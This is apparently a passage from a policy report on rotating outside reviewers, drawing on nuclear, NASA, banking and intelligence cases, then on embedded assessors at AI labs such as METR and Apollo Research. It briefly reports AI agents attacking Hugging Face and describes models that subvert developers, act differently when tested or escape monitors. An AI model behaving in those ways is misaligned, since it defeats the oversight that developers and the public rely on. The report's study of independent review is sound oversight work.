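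The best rate of turnover depended on how quickly members adopted the code. When they adopted it quickly, moderate turnover increased what the organisation knew, but too much reduced it, because people left before their knowledge had entered the code. When they adopted it slowly, the organisation kept enough variety without newcomers, so turnover only reduced its knowledge. NASA, as Vaughan describes it, sounds like an organisation whose members adopted the code quickly.

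March also ran a version of the simulation in which the right answers changed over time. Without turnover, the organisation's knowledge got steadily worse, because its members had stopped disagreeing and could no longer notice that the answers had changed. Some turnover prevented this. AI labs resemble this version more than the one with fixed answers, since they may learn nothing about this year's model from a test that was hard for last year's.

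A lab can't use the simulation to decide how many reviewers to replace, though. March's organisation knows which members understand the world better than it does, and it learns only from them. A lab that hears a warning about a danger nobody has seen yet doesn't know whom to believe. It may dismiss the one newcomer who is right, as the chatroom teams in Phlegar and colleagues' experiment often did, and then turnover has its drawbacks without the benefit.

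### Changing the judge and keeping the crew

Most of the evidence for rotation concerns people who judge somebody else's work, while most of the evidence against it concerns people who produce something together. The Wipro programmers and the pilots needed to know their colleagues. The FDA investigators gave less useful verdicts when they returned to people they had already judged. A lab can act on both findings. Two assessors who have worked as a pair for years could review one team's biology tests this year and a different team's next year. They would still know each other and the biology, but each team would be new to them.

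Regularly breaking up the team that tests a model is different from rotating outside reviewers. It would disrupt the relationships that seem to prevent defects, and none of the studies of inspectors and auditors suggests that it would make the team's judgment more independent. The team's members would still work for the same lab and want it to release the model.

Rotation also suits some reviewing tasks better than others. A newcomer is well placed to notice that a danger threshold has drifted. But finding a gap like the disabled filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms takes knowledge of the lab's systems, which a reviewer may have only just acquired when their term ends. So the lab could replace the people who judge its arguments more often than the people who inspect its systems.

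Embedded assessors are the hardest case because they see the same insiders every day, like bank examiners who work inside a single large bank. *Unpacking Team Familiarity* found that software teams benefited more from familiarity when members had gained it by working in the same place. Embedded assessors will probably learn a lab's workings faster than remote ones, but they may also adopt its assumptions faster.

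Replacing an outside reviewer is worthwhile only if the successor can do the job. The successor needs enough expertise to catch up quickly, access to the predecessor's files, and the same standard for what counts as an acceptable risk. Someone other than the lab should choose the successor. Otherwise the lab could use rotation to replace its most demanding reviewer with a more lenient one.

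## What have other high-risk fields gained from outside reviewers?

Researchers could study rotating inspectors because they had records of thousands of factory visits. Reactor accidents and shuttle losses are too rare to study this way, so most of the evidence on outside reviewers in other high-risk fields comes from investigations after something went wrong. These investigations can't show how often outsiders prevent accidents, but they describe what particular reviewers could see, who had to listen to them, and what they overlooked.

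### Reviewers from other nuclear plants

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nine months later the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that evaluates its members' plants alongside the government's inspectors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

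An INPO team has about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest join for a single visit from plants that the company under review doesn't run. Each team therefore includes both experienced reviewers and newcomers. Teams visit each site every two years. INPO matches the industry's salaries to hire people who know as much as those they evaluate. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $1.5 million per site.

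INPO's evaluation teams see nearly everything in a plant. *Observation of INPO Evaluation Process at Point Beach Nuclear Plant* (Polich, 1991) describes a two-week evaluation that Polich watched for the NRC. The evaluators aimed to inspect every part of the plant, including the containment building around the reactor. They followed repair jobs, interviewed mechanics and managers, and wrote each physical defect on a blue card. They then gave the plant's staff copies of 25 to 75 cards and a few days to report whether they had already known about each defect and when they expected to fix it. The evaluation therefore tested both the plant's condition and how well its staff knew its problems.

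The plant also has to respond to each finding, and INPO decides whether the response is good enough. The plant reports its progress after six months and again six weeks before the next evaluation.

Polich also noticed some weaknesses. The evaluators recorded facts accurately but did not always convey how serious those facts were. INPO's senior managers had to approve every finding, so only significant ones reached the final report. INPO also had no method to ensure that a team checked every performance objective, because it assumed trained observers would notice the problems that mattered. NRC inspectors were freer than INPO's evaluators to ask "what if?" questions.

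At a private meeting each year, INPO's president reads out every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5, to the chief executives of all the member companies. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain why at the meeting. The industry's insurer can see the grades and charges well-rated plants less. The public never sees the grades, but INPO tells the NRC about serious problems.

INPO most clearly made a difference at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job. INPO was not satisfied with the owner's response, so it sent more inspectors and more letters, and its concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant down in 1987. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for restarting, and several top executives lost their jobs. But the shutdown came more than two years after the first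 report, and an AI lab can release several models in that time.

The National Commission concluded that INPO appears to have improved safety, citing fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in radiation accident rates since the 1980s. But the government also changed its regulation after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience, so nobody knows how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised the rigour of some inspections and asked whether an industry-funded organisation can be impartial.

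International teams also visit new nuclear reactors to review them before startup, the nuclear equivalent of a lab's deployment review. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) runs some of these reviews, and the International Atomic Energy Agency runs others. WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) helps operators prepare for the visits.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped to one side. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel beside it, over an area of 20 to 30 square inches. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed for the purpose, was holding in the reactor's pressurised water. The audit office of the US Congress called this the most serious safety issue at an American reactor since Three Mile Island (GAO, 2004). The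 plant found the hole by chance, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

The water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which leaves deposits wherever it leaks. Staff had inspected the lid in 1996, 1998 and 2000 with a camera pushed through small drainage holes, and each time they left some of the deposits in place. In 2000 some staff were astonished by the amount and talked of "mountains" of boron on the videotape, but the plant still restarted.

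The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) describes how several groups of reviewers had a chance to catch the problem but fell short. Third-party reviewers noted the plant's long history of leaks and the corroded fasteners on one of its valves, but did not connect these signs. The plant's own review board concluded in 2001 that an active leak was fouling the air coolers, but the staff already knew this. Quality auditors praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the lid after reading a report about the cleaning, but they had not looked at the lid, watched the work or seen the videotapes. An independent safety engineering group inside the plant criticised its handling of leaks in 1999, with no apparent effect, and the plant disbanded the group the following year.

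Better access would have helped the auditors, and more authority might have helped the safety group. But the plant, most other operators and the NRC also expected boric acid on a hot lid to dry into harmless crystals. Tests had shown that acid from a leaking nozzle could eat away about four inches of steel a year, even when the leak was too small for instruments to measure. Few people at the NRC knew about those tests. An engineer visiting from another American plant would probably have shared the mistaken belief.

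A French engineer might have reached a different conclusion. France found the first crack in a nozzle of this kind in 1991, decided not to tolerate any, and later replaced most of its reactor lids. This suggests that a reviewer from an AI lab's own field can still be useful if they come from a place where people drew a different conclusion from the same evidence.

Davis-Besse also shows the danger of turnover, since new people can spot a slow change only if somebody shows them what things looked like before. Three different engineers had been responsible for the reactor's cooling system since 1995, and 11 of the plant's 21 system engineers had less than three years' experience in that job. The task force blamed high turnover for the lack of continuity between inspections of the lid. Someone who had seen the light dusting of acid in 1996 would have been more likely to understand what the large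 piles in 2000 meant.

Andrew Kadak, a nuclear engineer who taught the Davis-Besse case at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says INPO had given the plant its top grade. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Davis Besse Assignment* (2006), he argues that this shows INPO's evaluations are not effective. One plant can't prove that, since about 40 percent of sites hold the top grade and any grading system will make some mistakes. But the NRC also mistakenly rated the plant highly. At a 2003 workshop of its advisory committee, the chairman complained that "we give all green to Davis Besse and then it happens".

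In 1994, the NRC compared its assessment of Davis-Besse with INPO's and found them "in substantial agreement". Most of the corrosion came later, so both assessments may have been right at the time, but reviewers who share assumptions tend to agree whether or not they are right.

### Columbia and the safety offices

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) put as much blame on NASA's organisation as on the foam.

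After the loss of Challenger, a presidential commission told NASA to set up an independent safety office. NASA created one at its headquarters, but safety staff at the field centres still got most of their money from the projects they were supposed to check. Congress's auditors pointed this out in 1990. Thirteen years later, the board that investigated the loss of Columbia found the same arrangement in place. It had expected safety staff to be deeply involved in decisions about the shuttle, but found them mostly silent.

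Outside reviewers had mixed success in foreseeing the space shuttle's safety problems. In 1996 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo fire of 1967, reviewed a contract that moved much of the shuttle's safety work to a private company. It concluded that the change had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, NASA asked another team to review the shuttle. That team reported that NASA was using past successes to justify taking more risk, that its safety organisation was not independent enough, and that the shuttle program was "too insular".

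The 1999 findings largely matched the conclusions the Board reached four years later. NASA set up a group to respond to them, but the communication problems persisted until the accident. In 2002 a third group suggested that an independent safety office hold one of three "keys" to every launch, so that no shuttle could fly without its consent. The Board considered this solution imperfect but agreed that such an office should be able to stop a launch.

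Even NASA's own experts struggled to reach the people in charge. While Columbia was in orbit, a team of engineers studied the foam strike and wanted images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. According to the Board, the team had the right expertise but a "fuzzy" charter and little direct connection to the mission managers. The Board considered that weak connection the most compelling reason for the poor communication about the debris.

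After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the US Navy separated the managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule from the engineers who decide which designs are acceptable and from the staff who check compliance. Managers can choose only among designs the engineers have approved. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. By 2011 it had lost none that met the standard introduced after the Thresher sank. The Navy also changed its materials, testing, training and paperwork at the same time, so the separation of roles may not explain all of the improvement.

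### NASA's centre for second opinions

NASA founded the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003. According to *Purpose, Principles, and Challenges of the NASA Engineering and Safety Center*, the center's job includes bringing alternative technical opinions to senior managers.

 

The centre's money comes from NASA's Office of the Chief Engineer, so the projects it reviews can't cut its funding. Klamper, who interviewed the centre's director for Space News, put the budget at about $50 million a year. This pays for the centre's own tests and analysis. NASA recruits the centre's experts from its own field centres, other government agencies, companies and universities, so a typical team includes both NASA staff from outside the project and people from outside NASA.

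Reviewers from within the same organisation can still bring an outside perspective. When engineers from NASA's human and robotic missions first worked together at the centre, they argued intensely and found that they thought about risk quite differently. NASA also says the centre sometimes disagreed with a project about whether it was ready to launch, and could then take its view to the Chief Engineer and ultimately to the head of the agency.

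In an early case, the centre held up a flight of the X-43A, an experimental hypersonic aircraft, until the project had properly dealt with a team member's dissenting opinion about its aerodynamics, according to Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004). The centre made sure that an insider's doubt got an answer, which is help that Leon Ray did not have with the O-rings. The X-43A flew successfully in March 2004, but nobody knows whether it would have failed without the delay.

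The centre's overall record is just as hard to judge. Its first director, Ralph Roe, told Federal News Network that it had completed more than 1,000 assessments in about 20 years and made "a tremendous impact". But the number of assessments doesn't measure how many failures the centre prevented, and Roe was describing an organisation he used to run.

### Weapons laboratories that check each other

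The closest parallel to reviewing an AI lab's secret work is reviewing nuclear weapons. The Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore laboratories both design nuclear explosives for the United States, which has not tested one since 1992. Each laboratory therefore has to use computer simulations, old test data and partial experiments to judge whether its ageing weapons still work. AI labs face a similar difficulty because they can't test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon by letting a person try to build one.

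Specialists from each laboratory review the other's work. They have the necessary security clearances and enough expertise to follow the details, and they use computer codes that their own laboratory developed. They also have a reason to be thorough, since the two laboratories have been rivals since the 1950s.

In *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a committee of the US National Academies judged these reviews to be generally sound. It was more worried about design skills. The laboratories had not taken a competing design as far as a prototype in more than two decades, and the committee recommended that they do so again, without nuclear tests. Design experience also matters for reviews, because people who have never built something may not know where it tends to go wrong. Sandia, which is responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts, has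 no equivalent rival, so it has to rely more on internal reviewers.

The public can't check how many serious errors the cross-reviews have caught, because the details are mostly secret. The committee could say the process looked sound, but it couldn't compare the laboratories with similar ones that had no cross-review.

Two AI companies would find this harder to copy. Los Alamos and Livermore are funded by the same government department, which is entitled to see all their secrets. AI companies compete for customers, and each could use what it learned from a review in its own products. A single company could still imitate part of the arrangement by having two teams assess the same model with separately built tests. This would keep the secrets inside the company, but both teams would depend on the same employer for their pay.

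### Chemical plants and cold eyes

A federal rule, 29 CFR 1910.119(e), requires American chemical plants and refineries that handle large amounts of dangerous substances to analyse what could go wrong. A team with expertise in engineering and operations must do the analysis. At least one member must be an employee with experience of the specific process, and one must know the method of analysis. The rule doesn't require the team to include an outsider.

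It is stricter about what happens afterwards. The employer must promptly address the team's findings, document how it resolved them and set a schedule for any changes. A qualified team has to update the analysis at least every five years. But a team can carry old assumptions into an update. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated and criticised the hazard analyses of the unit involved, which teams had revisited in 1998 and 2003.

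Many companies go further than the rule requires and arrange a "cold eyes" review, in which engineers from outside a project examine its design before construction or start-up. The reviewers usually see the drawings and calculations, but the company decides whether they can delay either step. The evidence for these reviews comes mostly from the experience of engineers who have taken part in them, and there are few comparisons of projects with and without them.

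A reviewer who is new to an operation still needs somebody to act on the findings. Bill Campbell, a former senior manager at Shell, led a safety review there in 1999. After a gas leak killed two men on the company's Brent Bravo platform in 2003, he said that Shell had ignored his warnings. The National Commission notes that Shell denied that it had operated at high levels of risk.

### Examiners who work inside banks

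The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, stations examiners inside the largest banks. They can see confidential records, attend meetings and demand changes, which is more than almost any outside reviewer of an AI lab can do. Yet the examiners in New York did not stop the banks from taking the risks that led to the 2008 financial crisis.

The president of the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why. In his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), based largely on interviews with New York Fed staff, Beim described the organisation as too deferential to banks and too fond of consensus. Employees were afraid to contradict their bosses, and the search for agreement weakened their criticisms. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in". Beim recommended hiring people who would think independently,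 even if some of them were disruptive.

In 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, and placed her at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and the New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She said it was punishing her for her findings, while the New York Fed said the reason was her performance. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding whether she was right about Goldman.

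Beim's report is good evidence of what the staff thought, but he wrote it after the crisis, when everybody knew the outcome. He also didn't compare the embedded examiners with others who worked from a distance. Much of the deference he described came from the examiners' own managers, and rotating examiners between banks would not have changed that. The NRC also posts inspectors at plants and moves them on after at most seven years. Even so, Kadak thinks the inspector at Davis-Besse failed to press his superiors about the signs of a leak.

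### Team B and outsiders with a known opinion

Team B is the example of outsiders who deferred too little. In 1976 conservative critics thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union, and the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let outside experts reassess the evidence. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired the best-known of the three panels, which studied Soviet strategic aims.

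The panel had excellent access. Its members saw the CIA's secret data and argued their case face to face with the agency's analysts, many of whom were younger and less practised in debate. But the panel's own report acknowledges that the organisers deliberately picked people known for taking a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the CIA did.

The panel expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had about half that many. When the panel found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. By that reasoning, the panel could not have been reassured whether it found a weapon or not. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, later concluded in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that virtually all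 of the panel's criticisms were wrong.

A 1989 CIA review found that the agency's estimates from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s had also been wrong, generally overstating how fast Soviet nuclear forces would modernise. The agency's critics had thought the estimates were too low. The organisers had therefore chosen outsiders to correct an error the CIA was not making, and the outsiders pushed the estimates further from the truth. A lab takes the same risk if it picks reviewers because they are alarmed about AI, or because they are relaxed about it. It could reduce that risk by choosing reviewers who disagree with each other.

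### Access, answers and a line to the top

The cases differ in what the reviewers could see, whether anyone had to answer them, and whom they could reach.

| Reviewers | What they saw | Did anyone have to answer? | Whom they could reach | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO at Peach Bottom | The whole plant | Yes | Chief executives and the NRC | The plant shut down and executives left |
| NASA's centre, on the X-43A | Project data and its own analysis | Yes, before the flight | The head of NASA | One engineer's doubt got an answer |
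| Quality auditors at Davis-Besse | Paperwork about the lid | They raised no problem with the lid | The plant's managers | They praised an incomplete cleaning |
| NASA's 1999 shuttle team | Shuttle systems and maintenance | NASA responded, but could fly regardless | NASA's leadership | The main problems persisted |
| New York Fed examiners | The inside of the bank | Yes, if their managers backed them | The New York Fed's leadership | They deferred to the banks |
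| Team B | The CIA's secret data | Yes, in debate | The director of the CIA | They overstated the threat |

The reviewers at Peach Bottom and on the X-43A had all three advantages: they could check things firsthand, the people under review had to respond, and someone senior was waiting for the result. The Davis-Besse auditors did not check things firsthand. The 1999 shuttle team saw the problem and reported it to the right people, but NASA could keep flying without fixing it. The power to delay a launch seems to matter more than being able to write to the person who approves it.

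The New York Fed and Team B show that these advantages aren't enough. The Fed's examiners had extensive powers but worked for managers who did not want a confrontation. Giving reviewers more power also makes it more important to choose them well. Team B's errors had more influence because the group had the attention of the CIA's director.

In the X-43A, Davis-Besse and Shell cases, someone inside the organisation had raised a concern before the outcome was known. An outsider can help there without discovering anything new, by finding the worried insider and insisting that the concern gets a reply. This doesn't work for an error like the one about dry boric acid, which hardly anyone in the American industry questioned.

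### How much the cases can prove

Researchers have tested almost none of these schemes against a comparison group, and they probably never could for the worst accidents, which are too rare. Suppose a severe accident happens once in 2,000 years of running a reactor, and outside reviews halve the risk. If half of America's 104 reactors had reviews, 40 years of operation would produce, on average, about one accident in the group without reviews and half an accident in the other. Even if the reviews did nothing, chance could easily produce one accident in the group without reviews and none in the other.

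The effect of outside reviewers is also hard to separate from that of other reforms. After Three Mile Island, Thresher and Columbia, the organisations changed their reviewers, equipment, training, rules and leaders. The accidents frightened people too, which may have made them more careful for a few years regardless of any reforms.

Choosing cases by their outcome also biases the evidence. Investigators write long reports about accidents, so it is much easier to find reviewers who missed something than reviewers who prevented a disaster. And once investigators know that a plant had a hole in its reactor lid, they will find signs of a bad safety culture there. At the NRC workshop in 2003, committee member Dana Powers asked for a measure that had identified a troubled nuclear plant before anything happened, and nobody there could give him one.

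Smaller failures are common enough to count, and INPO's blue cards are one way to count them. If a plant already knew about 60 of the 75 defects on the cards at one visit but only 40 of 75 at the next, its managers learn, without waiting for an accident, that the plant may be getting worse at finding its own defects.

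## How do AI labs use outsiders now, and what have the outsiders found?

Until recently, outside reviewers of AI labs had less access than INPO's inspectors, who can look at a whole nuclear plant and whose questions its operators have to answer. The reviewers mostly saw a model shortly before its release, or a risk report that the lab had already written. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let assessors from other organisations work inside their offices. Most of these arrangements are too new to have produced findings, so the best evidence comes from METR, which had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year.

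### Who reviews inside the labs

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of safety leaders who advise the company's leadership under its Preparedness Framework. The group reads one report on what a model can do and another on the model's safeguards. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, required the group's membership to rotate yearly, although the leadership could reappoint people for continuity.

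A lab has already written down something like Vaughan's proposal, but the people who rotate under this rule are employees chosen by the leaders they advise. Those leaders can reappoint anyone, so the panel could change every year or stay the same for a decade.

At Anthropic, staff from outside the writing team criticise draft risk reports, while Google DeepMind uses senior councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council or the parent company's Trust and Compliance Council review the plan for dealing with a model that reaches a warning level. A council drawn from across a company probably includes some people from outside the team whose plan it reviews. But members from different departments can still have a stake in the same model, since a product manager and a safety researcher may both have spent a year working on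 it.

The law puts a little pressure on labs to use outsiders. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose with each new frontier model how far outside evaluators were involved. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has stronger requirements. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for severe risks, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they search early and can't find anyone suitable. Neither requires rotation, so a company could comply with either while using the same outsiders every year.

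### From testing models to working inside the lab

For several years, labs used external assessors mainly as testers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it had given early and near-final versions of its o3 model to government institutes in the US and UK and to METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it also had biology specialists try their own scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request, however harmful. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Biologists can judge the help to an expert from experience, but they have to guess what a beginner would find hard.

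The contract excerpts that OpenAI published require these assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing, and they make both the assessors' work and the terms of the agreement confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors whatever their findings, and some declined the money.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model also misses a lot. A model may do harm inside the company long before its release. The procedures around the model may be unsafe, for example if a monitor doesn't cover every deployment. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research says no test of a final version could have caught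 the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

Public alarm about that attack led both companies to promise outside evaluators more access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving them "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools. Anthropic can make METR redact sensitive details but can't veto its reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

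OpenAI announced its programme a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organisations and a separate task for each:

- Apollo Research will check whether training has rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether models have tried it, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Within that run METR sets its own priorities.
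- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Three of the agreements are public in enough detail to compare:

| Assessors | People and time | What they can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with no fixed end | Internal tools and data, much as an employee would | Its conclusions and any evidence that Anthropic does not redact |
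| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, some of OpenAI's tests and many past transcripts | Results on released models only, after redactions |

The rule on released models severely limits what Transluce can publish. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce can't publish any results about such models. If its worst finding is about one of them, the public won't hear about it until OpenAI releases the model, if it ever does.

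The assessors also differ in whom they can talk to. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees for its autumn assessment. At OpenAI, Apollo Research can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it has to bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

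Apollo Research also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned over lunch that the monitoring doesn't cover one of the company's platforms, Apollo Research could ask OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI declined, Apollo Research could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but the engineer may not want to start a formal process by talking, and outsiders often learn of gaps like the disabled filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms from chance remarks.

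Both companies screen assessors for conflicts of interest, and OpenAI reviews each Transluce employee before the work starts. OpenAI's rules for the pilot also include "cool off periods". In other industries, such a period delays moves between a regulator and the companies it regulates, so that reviewers aren't tempted to favor a company they hope to work for. The delay doesn't limit how long a reviewer can keep assessing the same team.

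### The same assessor, again and again

The labs seem to want long relationships with assessors. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that "sustained relationships" help everyone keep ahead of new risks, and told NPR that it expects to deepen its current ones. Transluce plans to return in early 2027 with broader access.

Of the outside assessors, METR has gone furthest. Its list of publications includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, as well as stress tests of the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, which found several new vulnerabilities. Evidence from FDA inspections suggests that a lab's executives should worry when the same assessor visits for a fifth time.

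METR shows no obvious sign of becoming more lenient, since it published two of its more critical reviews in May and November 2026. Its judgement could still become less accurate, as happened with the FDA's returning investigators, even though they criticised plants as often as before. But returning has also helped METR. Its May review used documents that Anthropic had shared for the previous one, including answers to more than two dozen questions. A new assessor would have had to ask again, or might not have known what to ask.

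METR has also compared companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR their most capable internal model and a lot of private information about how they used and monitored AI. Someone who has seen four labs can notice when one treats as normal something the other three don't, as the French engineers did with cracked reactor nozzles. Such an assessor could know the field without spending all its time with one company.

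### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's May 2026 review covered one section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model already did too well on most of the company's tests for the scores to rule anything out. So Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The company reported that none thought it could.

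METR obtained the questions and found problems with nearly every part of the survey. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Someone who put the chance at 45 percent and someone who put it at 0.1 percent would have given the same answer, so that answer couldn't justify calling a risk very low. People could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to rule a danger threshold in or out, and one heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them. In a trial it ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower.

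Anthropic also followed up with only the five of the 16 (31 percent) who had at first given an answer other than "unlikely". It concluded that they had misunderstood the question or become more doubtful about the model on reflection. That may be true of all five, and METR saw no reason to think that anyone had put strong pressure on them, though it read only summaries of the conversations. But if two people misread the question and gave an alarming answer, and two others misread it and gave a reassuring one, checking only the alarming answers would correct just the first two mistakes.

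One of the five never answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the reply as a no. The accurate summary was that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent and one did not answer. A single reply hardly changes the risk, but no reader of the public report could have discovered the error. METR learned of it only through private correspondence.

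METR's broadest objection was that even if AI can't replace a researcher, progress could still speed up dramatically if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. The survey didn't address that possibility.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use with no credible report of the model automating an important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Much of the evidence that persuaded it therefore did not exist when Anthropic released the model. METR began its official review on 6 March, after the release, and published it nine weeks later. A review like that can improve the next report, and Anthropic did plan to correct this one, but it comes too late to stop the release. If a model turns out to be dangerous, there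 also won't be months of harmless use to make up for a weak argument about its risk.

Some people at Anthropic knew about the miscounted answer and had interpreted it generously. The one-sided follow-up looks more like a blind spot, because each message to a colleague would have seemed like ordinary diligence. A survey researcher with no knowledge of AI might have spotted it in minutes.

### How close to a factor of 2?

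METR did a much deeper study between August and October 2026, when its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Whether Anthropic has reached its early warning threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress depends on the answer.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on a scale combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

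The interval around the 1.9 estimate is too wide for a lab to know whether the true figure is above or below 2. If the upper half of the interval follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 40 percent. The disagreement over methods, which that calculation leaves out, adds to the uncertainty. METR also got a figure of only 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

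METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra year's progress, and other causes, such as more computing power, would account for 0.2.

In its public risk report that August, Anthropic had acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read and in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been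 more informative than the public wording.

The public wording was accurate about the central estimate but misleading about how close it was to a number that would have had consequences. In its review of the August report's section on automated research, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

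People at Anthropic had seen the uncertainty and written it down, but nobody outside the company could compare the two versions and say publicly that they gave different impressions. An outsider working inside the company could have made the same comparison and asked for better wording, but probably couldn't have published the comparison over the company's objections.

Readers still have to take a good deal on trust. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers go faster, which is both a safety concern and a commercial one. METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several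 plausible interpretations. Other outsiders, who can't examine that evidence for now, might have interpreted it differently.

### Reviewers on the payroll

Less is public about what internal reviewers find. The clearest case is the review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report by the company's own Alignment Stress-Testing team, which agreed with the report's overall judgment but questioned parts of the reasoning. METR, an external reviewer, came to much the same conclusion.

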